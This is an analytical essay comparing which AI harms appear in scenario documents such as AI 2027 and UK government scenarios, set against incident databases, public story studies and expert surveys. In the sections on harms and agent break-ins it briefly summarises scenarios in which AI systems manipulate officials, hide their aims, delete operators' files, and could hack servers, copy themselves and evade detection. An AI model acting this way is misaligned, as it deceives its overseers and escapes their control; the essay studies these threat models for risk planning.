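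In the audited passages of *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, 12 of the 24 subdomains of harm are central, 9 are mentioned and 3 are absent. For the UK set, the counts are 9 central, 8 mentioned and 7 absent. *AI 2027* therefore touches on 21 subdomains, one more than the broadest document in the repository. It is clearly about more than a single danger, but this comparison overstates its breadth because a passing remark is enough to count here, whereas the repository's documents were written to classify risks.

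Neither text mentions discrimination, worse performance for some groups, or environmental harm. None of these harms requires AI to become more capable than it is now. Both texts discuss electricity, but only as something AI development needs. *AI 2027* gives the power draw of its datacentres in gigawatts but doesn't mention the effects of generating that power on air or water.

Some of the other omissions are plainly scope choices. *AI 2027* says in a footnote that whether AI systems are sentient doesn't matter to its story. The Government Office for Science describes its framing as "techno-political" and acknowledges that none of its main uncertainties is explicitly about effects on society. It suggests that policymakers work out the consequences for loneliness, job quality and inequality themselves. Neither text explains why it leaves out discrimination or environmental harm, so these omissions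 are more likely to be blind spots, though the writers may have considered both harms without saying so.

The "central" code also gives little indication of how severe a harm becomes. By October 2027 in *AI 2027*, AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, yet unemployment has risen by only 1% in a year. In *AI 2040*, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. Much the same team therefore wrote two very different futures for workers, although *AI 2040* is a plan and covers many more years.

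### Which people appear

The second part of the audit covers who bears the harm. A group counts only if the text includes something specific about that group. Otherwise, every group would count as central in *AI 2027*, because its bioweapon kills everyone.

| Affected population | *AI 2027* | UK scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Central: an AI manipulates the officials who rely on it | Mentioned: young people become less resilient |
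| Workers | Central: junior programmers struggle to find work | Central: large-scale job losses |
| Bystanders | Mentioned: people who refuse to use AI fall behind | Mentioned: voters whom hostile states target |
| People outside the US and China | Mentioned: allied governments stay uninformed | Central: the UK economy depends on the US |
| People whom institutions already serve badly | Absent | Absent |

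In *AI 2027*, countries other than the US and China appear mainly as governments. European leaders hold summits, and India, Israel and Russia join the calls for a pause. Taiwan comes up several times as a source of chips and a possible target for invasion, but the passages don't mention the people who live there. This is perhaps natural in a story about decisions in Washington, Beijing and one company's offices. The UK set focuses on the UK because it exists to help British policymakers.

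Institutions already serve some people badly, such as a disabled man whose benefits an automated system stops by mistake and who can't get anyone to hear his appeal. In "Slow Burn", public opposition discourages some uses of AI in healthcare, education and criminal justice, so he might be spared. In "Augmented Growth", another scenario in the UK set, AI transforms public services. Its summary describes the economic boom and the new jobs, but not whether anyone gets a worse service than before.

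### Who gets hurt in the incident records

Records of real incidents provide a different check because they show who has already been harmed. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examines 499 publicly reported incidents involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video. Two of the researchers coded each incident for what went wrong, the harm it caused and up to two kinds of victim.

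Most of the incidents harmed people or organisations that weren't using the system. Victims included people who appeared in fake pornography without their knowledge, companies that lost money to imitations of their executives, and magazine editors flooded with machine-written submissions. Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents, or about 40%. Hallucination, where a system presents something false as fact, contributed to 56 and was the most frequent cause of harm to users.

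The two scenarios include very little of this. The *AI 2027* passages mention scams as something a well-trained model should refuse to help with. The UK passages cover political fakes but not fraud or fake pornography. Giving these harms little space may be reasonable in a story about superintelligence, since the most common harm today needn't be the most important one in 2030. It is harder to defend in a set of scenarios that officials designed for every area of policy, although the Government Office for Science warns that existing harms could become much worse.

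The incident records aren't a neutral standard, however. The databases treat an incident as a single event, so they mostly miss harms that build up slowly, such as the loss of skills or damage to the climate. This is partly why environmental harm is rare in the records too, with only three of the 499 incidents involving the resources that AI consumes. Li and colleagues also warn that sensational subjects such as deepfakes may be over-reported, while companies have little reason to publicise faults in their own products. When a report didn't make clear whether anyone was harmed, the coders assumed that someone was.

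The finding about bystanders also doesn't hold for AI in general. Li and colleagues contrast their results with a study by Velázquez and colleagues of 639 incidents involving many kinds of AI. In that study, the vast majority of incidents harmed the person dealing directly with the system, and most were not malicious. Li and colleagues think the results differ because generative AI causes harm in different ways from older systems. The methods may also explain some of the difference, since Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify the incidents. A scenario group that relied on only one of these studies would get a misleading idea of who needs protection.

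Newspapers also affect which harms get recorded, because many of the reports in the AI Incident Database come from them. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected about 31,000 English-language articles on AI from the US, the UK, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, dated January 2022 to October 2024. They used a language model to pick out the articles that described an effect of AI, then used a model to sort the negative effects into the MIT repository's seven domains.

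Across coverage in the six countries, socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most prominent overall, but they made up a much smaller share in India and Israel than in the other four. In the US, right-leaning outlets gave most attention to malicious actors, and left-leaning outlets to socioeconomic and environmental risks. Risks in how people relate to AI, such as overreliance, got less attention overall.

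People seem to rely partly on what they have read when they estimate causes of death. If scenario writers think of dangers in the same way, the newspapers a group reads could matter as well as its members' professions, though Allaham and colleagues didn't test this. On the one measure above, South African coverage was closer to British and Australian coverage than to Indian coverage, which is a reason not to expect a single "Global South" view of AI. The most prominent domain combines job losses with pollution, so its prominence doesn't show that newspapers cover the environmental harm missing from both scenarios. The sample is also uneven, because paywalls and missing pages left the researchers with fewer than a fifth of the articles they had selected.

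### Break-ins by AI agents

Both scenarios include cyberattacks and AI systems that act against their operators' wishes, but the audited passages give little attention to outside organisations that an AI might break into. In the January 2027 chapter of *AI 2027*, a safety team does find that a model could hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection if it escaped. But the story's most dangerous systems stay in the datacentre, hide their aims and win more and more trust. According to a footnote, escape is possible but not the most likely route, because the AI would probably lose more than it gained once people noticed.

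In the audited part of *AI 2027*, the US and China launch cyberattacks on each other, and organisations outside the race don't appear as targets. Allied countries mostly don't find out what is happening. Britain's AI testers, for example, hear nothing about the newest model because its developer has only promised to share models before releasing them publicly.

In the UK scenario "Slow Burn", AI agents sometimes surprise their own operators, for example by deleting emails or documents, but the consequences are limited. Another UK scenario, "Open Frontier", describes serious consequences from new threats, including rogue systems.

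None of the audited passages tells a story in which an AI with no hostile aim breaks into a stranger's system while doing its assigned job, as might happen if someone set up a test badly. This failure may deserve its own story because it calls for different preparations. Strict limits on what the AI can reach might prevent it, but looking for hidden goals wouldn't.

### Harms that depend on the place

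*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) separates model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceive people or help someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risks arise when a particular institution uses the system on particular people. Orembo, who works at Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy, argues that international safety work measures model risks and largely overlooks deployment risks.

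The examples are ordinary ones, such as credit-scoring software that shuts informal workers out of loans or a welfare system that offers no way to appeal. Orembo also cites a UN scientific panel's finding that machines have mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides. A translation model could pass every test for dangerous capabilities and work well elsewhere, yet still make this mistake in a clinic whose patients speak a language that nobody tested.

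What happens after an AI system makes a mistake depends on the country. Orembo points out that many safety proposals assume working courts, a data protection authority with real powers, reliable electricity and a press that can expose failures. A company's published report on its model's weaknesses, for example, may change nothing in a country where no regulator or journalist will act on it.

Orembo's evidence is mainly the agenda of government AI safety institutes and a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026, where the safety session dealt with making national rules compatible. Orembo doesn't measure how much attention each kind of risk receives. The audit partly supports Orembo's argument, because the two scenarios leave out both worse performance for some groups and harm to people whom institutions serve badly. However, discrimination and unequal performance each have their own subdomain in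 the MIT repository, so researchers had already identified these harms and the scenario writers could have looked them up.

The stories about 2030 describe AI spreading through hospitals and public services, where mistranslation would harm more people even if the error rate stayed the same. This weakens the argument that mistranslation is a present-day fault for ordinary regulators to fix and doesn't belong in the stories.

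Orembo thinks African institutions need to produce their own evidence, perhaps through a regional safety institute under the African Union, because inviting more Africans to existing meetings wouldn't be enough. Without that evidence, an African member of a scenario group may have a well-founded worry but no test results to set beside those of the AI companies.

### Do writers on the Global South leave out loss of control?

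People concerned about everyday harms can also worry about catastrophe. Orembo calls the worries about advanced models legitimate. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* that these worries give governments in the Global South reason to act. They define highly capable AI as systems that perform economically valuable work at least as well as people, and they thought such systems could arrive within five to ten years.

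The paper describes six dangers: a harsher economy, more destructive wars, lasting authoritarian rule, manipulation, the further subordination of local cultures, and AI that doesn't act on human values. The last could cause great loss of life, possibly human extinction. Under the audit's rules, loss of control counts as central to the paper.

Their economic argument is that the same technology could do more damage in some countries than in others. Many poorer countries compete by offering cheap labour. Companies in rich countries send them call-centre and computing work, and later perhaps factory work. If AI can do these jobs for less, the companies may bring the work home and automate it. The poorer country then loses export income as well as jobs, while most of the gains go to the countries that own the AI. A scenario that covered only American programmers would leave out the lost export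 income.

The paper is good evidence that someone can take both everyday vulnerability and extinction seriously. It is weaker evidence that people outside the AI safety field would list extinction unprompted, because one lead author is affiliated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the other has been a policy fellow with an AI safety group at Harvard.

In *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, a guest essay for the AI Now Institute, Singh and Vale take nearly the opposite view, arguing that AI already threatens some people's existence through weapons, lost livelihoods and environmental damage. They argue that whether a danger is existential depends on how exposed and vulnerable people are, as well as on the danger itself. Losing call-centre work, for instance, might be survivable in a country with good unemployment benefits but could threaten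 lives in one without them.

The essay discusses loss of control, but mostly as a distraction from these harms. Singh and Vale chose this deliberately and give reasons, but it could still be a serious mistake. They say that present and near-term risks to the Global South are equal in magnitude to those in discussions of superintelligence, but they don't estimate either. They also don't measure how much money or attention one set of problems takes from the other. A planner could accept everything they say about weapons and electronic waste and still want a plan for AI that people can't switch off.

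Of these three pieces, one makes loss of control a main concern, one accepts it in passing, and one sets it aside, so they don't show that writers on the Global South generally leave it out. They are also arguments, not scenarios, and none comes from a trade union, so how labour groups would treat loss of control in a scenario remains untested. Two of the pieces cover the three harms missing from *AI 2027*. Orembo's article discusses discrimination and unequal performance, and Singh and Vale's essay discusses environmental harm.

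## Do people outside the AI field imagine different harms?

The groups behind the best-known AI scenarios include researchers, officials and investors, but hardly anyone invited simply because AI will affect them. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) asked people from a wider range of backgrounds to write scenarios for *Anticipating Impacts*.

In August and September 2023, the researchers recruited 156 residents of EU countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. A third were ordinary news consumers. Another third were "content creators", who had worked in journalism, marketing or creative writing. The researchers called the rest "technology developers", but anyone employed in information technology qualified, whether or not they had worked on AI. Most people in all three groups may therefore have been outside the AI field.

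### Short stories about AI and the news

Each person wrote a story of about 300 words in which generative AI harms the news environment. They had to set it five years ahead in their own society and include a plot and characters with motives. The main character had to belong to the writer's group, so news consumers wrote about a news consumer and developers about a developer. The researchers added this rule after a trial run in which people struggled to imagine characters unlike anyone they knew. Before writing, everyone read a short introduction to what generative AI can do and its limits, including problems with accuracy, attribution and bias. Participants earned £11, and those who wrote the best tenth of the stories earned £2 more.

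The researchers then discarded 20 stories that weren't about generative AI or weren't about news. They removed another 17 that a machine might have written, each of which showed at least two of four warning signs: a high score from a detection program, less than 20 minutes spent writing, less than two minutes spent reading the instructions, and the researchers' own suspicion on reading the text. This left 119 stories, 35 by consumers, 41 by creators and 43 by developers.

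The study excluded a third of consumers' stories, more than for either of the other groups, mainly because 12 of the 20 off-topic stories came from them. Off-topic stories are no use in a study of AI and news, but in a scenario workshop they could be a sign that the scoping question is too narrow.

To classify the harms, two researchers independently coded the same 30 stories, compared their results and agreed on a list. One of them then coded the remaining stories, adding new harms as they came up, and the whole team discussed the result. The final list has 50 harms in ten themes. The table below, tallied from the researchers' own table, shows how many harms in each theme each group mentioned at least once.

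| Theme | Harms in theme | Consumers | Creators | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Work | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Autonomy of people and machines | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Legal rights | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Quality of the media | 16 | 7 | 12 | 11 |
| Security | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Trust in the media | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Politics | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Social cohesion | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
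| Education | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| All themes | 50 | 33 | 26 | 30 |

Nine harms came up in all three groups, including misinformation, job loss, polarisation and difficulty in telling fact from fiction. Kieslich and colleagues point out that misinformation and job loss were already prominent in public debate. Two others, inaccuracy and bias, were in the introduction that everyone had just read, so the groups might not all have raised them without prompting.

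Outside this common ground, people tended to write about what they knew. Consumers described most of the harms to well-being, such as depression after online harassment. Creators named 12 ways journalism could get worse, and only they worried about the line between reporting and advertising. No creators wrote about the balance of control between people and machines. Only developers mentioned losing control of AI, although very few stories in any group dealt with autonomy.

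The researchers also say that developers brought up security, but their table lists cybersecurity as a consumers' concern, and the example they quote is a consumer's story about criminals who hack a radio station.

Nationality seems to have mattered too. Some Polish participants linked AI disinformation to Russia's war against Ukraine, but there were too few people from each country for a proper comparison.

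### How much did the groups really differ?

Consumers were the smallest group but named the most harms. Eleven of the 50 harms, including damage to mental health, appeared only in consumers' stories, so a panel of creators and developers would have missed them. Developers alone raised five harms, and creators alone raised four.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect of composition. The researchers' table shows whether anyone in a group raised a harm, not how many people did, so a harm that only one person thought of will appear in only one group. If two of the 119 writers thought of the same harm for reasons unrelated to their backgrounds, there would still be a 33% chance that both were in the same group. Like the Nordic insurance study, this one had only one panel of each kind.

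The rule about the main character also makes the results harder to interpret. Someone told to write about a news consumer is likely to describe how the news makes that person feel, whatever the writer's job. If some consumers had written about developers and some developers about consumers, the researchers could have separated the effect of the writer's background from that of the instruction.

The form of the question also affected who brought up copyright. According to the table, only consumers' stories raised it as a harm, even though creators have the most to lose. But when the researchers later asked what could reduce the harm, creators were especially likely to propose copyright protection, so they evidently knew about the problem.

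The sample was also narrower than its three job categories suggest. Of the 119 writers, 106 were white and 84 had at least a bachelor's degree, and the researchers invited only people who said they spoke fluent English. Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge that marginalised communities were largely missing. The sample may therefore have included few people whom institutions already serve badly, the group that was also absent from both scenarios in the audit.

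Even so, the stories include some of what is missing from the audited passages of *AI 2027* and the UK scenarios. Consumers and developers both wrote about discrimination. Several characters are bystanders, such as an illustrator who discovers that an AI has reused his drawing without permission, and a man who can't convince anyone that the evidence against him is false. The comparison is loose, because the participants were told to write about harm and the AI scenarios had other purposes.

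None of the 119 stories mentioned environmental costs, although expert reviews of generative AI had already identified them. The audited passages don't mention them either. Kieslich and colleagues note that their instructions directed attention to the media, and cite research showing that the public knows little about AI's environmental footprint. They recommend using stories from the public alongside expert assessments.

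The groups also disagreed about remedies, which matters for normative scenarios. Developers proposed most of the technical fixes, such as automated fact-checking. The researchers asked everyone whether a legal duty to label AI-generated content would change their story. Eleven creators (29%) thought it would have no effect, compared with seven developers (18%) and five consumers (15%). Sceptics in the three groups doubted that readers would notice the labels or that anyone could enforce the rule. The numbers are small, but anyone planning to rely on labelling would benefit from hearing those doubts early.

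### From harms to remedies

Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) later applied the same method to personal chatbots in *My Future with My Chatbot*, collecting scenarios that covered benefits as well as harms. The effects people imagined differed with their demographic traits and attitudes to AI. A panel balanced only by age and sex could therefore still produce a one-sided set of stories.

*Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026) compares citizens with legal professionals, and the EU with the US, on what could happen when people use generative AI in legal disputes. Participants wrote about both benefits and risks. Because the study makes both comparisons, the researchers can look at profession and jurisdiction separately, which the small national samples of 2023 didn't allow.

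Related work focuses on remedies. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025) uses pairs that name who should act and what they should do. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), lay people proposed 62 such pairs to address political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalist news. For example, they proposed that governments regulate news companies' use of AI and that technology companies offer classes in using AI well.

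Lay people then rated how important each proposal was and how much they agreed with it, while a panel of experts estimated its cost on a scale from 1 to 3. If any expert considered a proposal unworkable, it received a 4. Some check like this is useful because lay proposals can have serious flaws. For example, a complete ban on generative AI, which some people suggested in the 2023 study, could conflict with freedom of expression. But this rule lets one expert outweigh the rest of the panel, so it may be wise to record the reason for each 4.

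### What chatbot users notice and miss

People who live with a technology may not understand all the ways it can fail. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, tested this with 960 US adults. They wrote 24 short situations about a fictional chatbot called Waso, two for each of 12 kinds of failure, and based many of them on real incidents. The classification of failures came from the earlier analysis of 499 generative AI incidents, which several of the same researchers had worked on.

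Each participant saw one randomly chosen situation. About half saw only an ordinary use of the chatbot, Waso, and had to describe something that could go wrong. In one example, you are cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and ask Waso for a recipe. The other half also saw the failure, here a recipe that included a cereal with nuts but gave no warning, and judged how likely something similar was in real life. Both groups then described a possible consequence.

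Of the answers from people who had to imagine a failure, 27.8% described poor or unsatisfactory output and 26.7% described hallucination. Few mentioned malicious use, which was common in the 499 real incidents, or developers collecting and using data without proper permission. Li and colleagues conclude that people notice failures they can see in a chatbot's answers but are often unaware of those that begin earlier, when a company designs or releases the system.

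Participants rarely thought of malicious use unprompted, but they generally rated failures caused by the way people use AI as more likely than other kinds. Everyone who read about students breaking the rules by using the chatbot to write their essays considered it very likely. Only one person gave that rating to the chatbot replying with gibberish. The researchers suggest that news coverage may have made failures caused by people's use of AI familiar.

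If this is right, a panel of patients would be good at spotting wrong answers from a hospital's AI software, but less likely to ask whose medical records the developer had used to train it. Someone, perhaps a privacy lawyer or a person who had refused to use the system, would have to raise that question.

The survey offers some support for inviting people who refuse to use AI. Although 93% of participants used generative AI, the non-users more often raised problems with data. One of them described the technology as "built on the theft of intellectual properties". Concern about data may be why some of them avoid AI, rather than a result of avoiding it. Either way, an organiser who recruits only users could miss these concerns.

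The high share of users also means the sample doesn't represent the US public. About 85% of participants had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of adults in a national survey by the Pew Research Center. Participants had also answered an advertisement for a study of attitudes to generative AI, which probably attracted people interested in it.

"Unaware" may be too strong for some of the results. Participants had to name something that could go wrong in a particular situation, and someone thinking about a friend's nut allergy has little reason to mention training data. Most situations also cast the participant as the user, which Li and colleagues acknowledge may have discouraged people from imagining a malicious user.

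The survey also can't show that experts would have done better, because no group of experts answered the same questions. Eight experts did check whether each situation represented the intended failure, with four assigned to each situation. At least three of the four agreed in 21 of the 24 cases. Their disagreements over the other three suggest that some failures are hard to classify even for people who study them.

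The researchers left AI's demand for resources out of the 12 failures because it rarely shows up in a single conversation with a chatbot. That choice is sensible, but it means neither this survey nor the stories about news gave participants much chance to raise environmental harm. A planner who relied on both could wrongly conclude that the public doesn't care about it.

### Which risks do experts put first?

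*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study led from MIT in late 2025. The study asked 272 experts to rate the 24 kinds of risk in the AI Risk Repository, the same list as in the audit, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. Because the list was fixed, the answers show which risks experts consider serious, not which ones they would think of unprompted.

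The experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Assuming governments and companies took no further precautions, the experts expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competitive races, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information. The order of these five risks means little, because their average scores ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5.

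On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy, so some risks could qualify without killing anyone.

All the experts also chose up to three risks that worried them most. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common answer, followed by concentrated power (23.5%) and disinformation and influence campaigns (22.1%). Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these worries but twentieth by severity. Because the experts' choices varied so widely, a government that consulted three or four of them could end up with quite different priorities depending on whom it picked.

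Experts rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about, which gave specialists in neglected subjects more influence than they would have had in a vote of the whole panel. Only 34 experts claimed knowledge of environmental harm, compared with 163 for the difficulty of explaining how AI systems work. The environmental ratings implied a 12% chance of catastrophe even with practical, affordable precautions, as high as for weapons and cyberattacks. If those specialists are right, omitting environmental harm from the audited scenarios is a serious gap. But Saeri and colleagues warn that people may be especially worried about their own subject, and that domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do.

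The experts rated people who never use AI but are affected by it indirectly as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all of the risks. But the questionnaire explicitly asked about this group, and someone writing a scenario from scratch has no such prompt. Some of the gaps in AI scenarios may therefore come from what the writers were asked to do rather than from a lack of knowledge or concern.

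The questionnaire's harm scale didn't cover suffering by AI systems or animals, and experts found it hard to apply to AI welfare. Saeri and colleagues left the AI welfare ratings out of their charts and caution that the low scores don't mean the experts thought the subject unimportant.

### Who was on the expert panel?

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, says the panel included university researchers, government policymakers, staff from AI safety institutes and risk managers from banks and other large companies. The experts came from 37 countries but were concentrated in North America and Europe. Of the 211 whose region is known, 167 were in those two regions, three in Latin America and the Caribbean, and two in Africa. Of the 227 whose type of employer is known, 156 worked at universities or other research organisations and nine at leading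 AI companies. About 68% of the panel were men.

To join the panel, people needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. Having been wrongly refused a loan by an AI system wouldn't qualify someone. Some panellists had nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues note that such people may be more worried about AI than other experts.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an adviser to CFG and GO-Science, also contributed to the study, but one person among so many can't have changed the averages much.

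Saeri and colleagues report the panel's ratings as a whole and don't compare regions, employers or disciplines. The panel's two experts from Africa are too few to represent the continent in such a comparison. But there were enough panelists to compare North Americans with Europeans, and university researchers with people working elsewhere, at least on the risks that many of them rated. Without such comparisons, the study can't show whether a panel from Nairobi or São Paulo would have put the same risks first.

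### Experts are more hopeful than the public

People who study AI's dangers are only one kind of expert. The Pew Research Center's 2025 survey asked AI experts and the public about benefits as well as risks. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) compares Pew's results with those of a newer survey. It reports that 56% of Pew's experts viewed AI's long-term impact favourably, compared with 17% of the public. In the newer survey, the figures were 33% for people working on AI and language technology and 10% for the public.

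The specialists were more hopeful than the public in both surveys, but the gap was much wider in Pew's. Most of Pew's experts expected AI to benefit the economy and medical care. In the newer survey, neither a majority of practitioners nor a majority of the public expected an overall benefit in any area. Differences in the samples, questions or dates could have contributed to these differing results, so neither survey gives a fixed measure of how far experts and the public disagree.

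Specialists and the public agree more about what could go wrong. Inaccurate information was among the most pressing concerns in both surveys. Misinformation also appeared in the stories of all three groups in the 2023 study, and false information was among the Delphi panel's most severe risks. An AI scenario that left it out would miss a harm that specialists and the public both expect.

The difference in hope could still affect which scenarios a group writes. A health ministry's workshop made up mostly of people like Pew's experts might assume that AI will improve medical care. Patients might not, though the experts could have good reasons for their optimism. Adding some of the Delphi's risk specialists would also bring in doubts about the benefits, but if the ministry invited "AI experts" without specifying which kind, it could get only one kind or the other.

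## Is narrow membership the cause of the gaps, and is it always a fault?

Critics of AI scenarios often blame a missing harm on the makeup of the group that wrote the scenario. That explanation holds only if a different group, working with the same purpose, method and length, would have included the harm. The closest test so far is probably the 2023 study that compared news consumers, content creators and technology developers, but its design left the effect of their backgrounds uncertain.

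There are at least four rival explanations for a gap. The writers may have left the topic out on purpose, or a single storyline may have had no room for it. The commissioner or the intended readers may not have wanted it. Or the organisers may have ended up with members who share a belief about AI, whatever their backgrounds. Each explanation implies that a different change would fill the gap.

| Explanation | What would fill the gap | Evidence from AI scenarios |
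|---|---|---|
| Members' backgrounds | Giving the same brief to people with other jobs and experiences | The three groups in the 2023 study raised different harms |
| Scope choice | Giving the same group a wider question | *AI 2027* says in a footnote that AI sentience doesn't matter to its story |
| A single storyline | Having the same group write several stories | The UK set has five stories and still has gaps |
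| Wishes of the commissioner or readers | Having the same group write for someone else | The *AI 2040* team moved its ideas about galaxies out of the main text for Washington readers |
| Members' beliefs | Finding people with the same backgrounds but other beliefs | No direct test |

The storyline explanation depends on how quickly a story becomes less likely as events are added. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Vague statements are more likely to be true, but the team thought specific ones were worth working through even when they were unlikely. If a writer adds five events to a story, each 70% likely given what came before, the longer story is only 17% as likely as the original (0.7^5). Anyone writing a single prediction therefore has a reason to leave out uncertain events,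 whatever their background. That reason doesn't apply to things that are already happening. AI systems already discriminate against some people, so mentioning this discrimination would have taken up space without making *AI 2027* less plausible.

### Which explanations can the evidence separate?

A scenario's purpose clearly affects its content, since much the same team described very different futures for workers in *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*. In an interview with Lawfare, one team member calls *AI 2040* deliberately a bit optimistic about the choices governments make. A critic who had read only one of the scenarios could easily have mistaken a choice made to suit its purpose for a limit of the team's imagination.

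The single storyline can't fully explain the gaps, because the audited parts of the UK set omit the same three harms as *AI 2027*: discrimination, worse performance for some groups, and environmental damage. One funder's wishes can't fully explain them either, since the UK government paid for the UK set and private donors paid for *AI 2027*.

The UK set also casts doubt on the simplest version of the claim that narrow membership causes the gaps. Officials responsible for health, education and justice joined its workshops, and some of them presumably knew about discrimination by automated systems. If the rest of the set also leaves out that discrimination, inviting people who knew about it wasn't enough to get it included. The question they had to answer, or how the writers used their contributions, may have mattered more.

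Background and belief are harder to separate. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many highly skilled machine-learning researchers knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least were also the least worried about catastrophe. Two panels of researchers with near-identical careers could therefore write very different scenarios. The survey can't show whether learning about safety makes people worry or whether worry leads them to learn about it.

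Beliefs can also affect forecasts of ordinary technical progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) than people who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that this link isn't logically necessary, because someone can expect rapid benchmark gains and still think those gains are weak evidence about human-level AI.

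If belief is the main cause, changing the mix of professions or nationalities would do little by itself. An organiser could replace half the engineers with nurses and economists, recruit them all through AI safety fellowships, and get much the same story. The audit contains slight evidence that fits this explanation. Of its three pieces about Africa and the Global South, the one that centred on loss of control had lead authors with ties to AI safety groups. But three pieces are too few to settle the question, and nobody has yet compared groups that differ in background but not belief, or in belief but not background.

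### The case for a small expert group

Some futures are hard to describe without a lot of shared technical knowledge. For example, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between AI that makes a company's staff 1.7 times as productive and AI that makes the company's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. The second is a much bigger change, because research also depends on other inputs, such as computing power. A group that confused the two could get every later date in its story wrong. If half the members need the difference explained, the group has less time to work out what follows from it.

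Learning a new field during a project is slow. A participant in a 2022 forecasting tournament, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, says that reading up on an unfamiliar subject took a lot of time, and recalls spending about 90 minutes on one early forecast about pandemics.

A small team can also keep a long story consistent. Each event in *AI 2027* limits what can happen next, and its authors could scrap a whole draft when it stopped making sense to them. A large committee whose members each add a favourite danger may cover more dangers but produce a story that nobody can use to rehearse a decision. Colleagues also have an advantage over strangers, who pooled their separate clues less well in the murder-mystery experiment.

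The other main argument is that the worst outcomes deserve most of the attention. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, gives a standard formula for risk:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Here the hazard is the probability of the dangerous event, the exposure is what it could destroy, and the vulnerability is the share of that it would destroy. Even a sceptical estimate of the hazard gives a large expected loss. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate short-term predictions) put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Multiplying that by about 8 billion people gives an expected loss of about 30 million lives, without counting future generations. Some AI safety researchers give far higher odds. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom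 more seriously?*, quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. A specialist who believes that has little reason to give equal space to 24 kinds of harm.

Benthall presents the formula but argues against this focus, saying that more mundane losses are far more likely and that "AI" is too imprecise a name for a hazard. The first objection doesn't defeat the argument, since an unlikely event can still have the larger expected loss. The second is more serious, because the calculation multiplies an enormous number by a probability that nobody can measure. The tournament's organisers also surveyed the public, and one commenter on their announcement notes that people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. A member of the institute's staff replied that this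 probably affected the tournament's forecasters less. But if the superforecasters' figure were even a thousand times too high, the expected loss would fall to about 30,000 lives.

The argument also supports giving the worst outcome most of the attention, but not all of it. A tenth page on an AI takeover probably helps a planner less than a first page on AI misdiagnosing patients. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, goes further, saying that the constant focus on the end of the world has made things worse while AI is already causing harm. That is possible, but the claim needs evidence that attention to one danger takes attention away from others.

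### How accurate was *AI 2027*?

Defenders of small groups can also point out that a worried minority took fast AI progress seriously when most people didn't. In 2021, before joining OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo published a forecast of the years up to 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who didn't notice its publication date could have taken it for a slightly garbled history of the period.

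*AI 2027* made more precise predictions, and two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), later checked them in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In February they concluded that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, with more data, their preliminary figure was about 75%. They judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on pace.

The results varied. The story had AI systems scoring 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the story's $18 billion. The company was worth $500 billion by October, whereas AI companies in the story had reached that value in June. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace. There are two figures because the scenario's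 published graph contained an error and didn't match the team's model.

A broader group of forecasters made some of the same mistakes. Respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 expected a score of 88% on the software test by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half. On these two measures, the small team was no more overoptimistic than the larger group, and its revenue forecast was more accurate.

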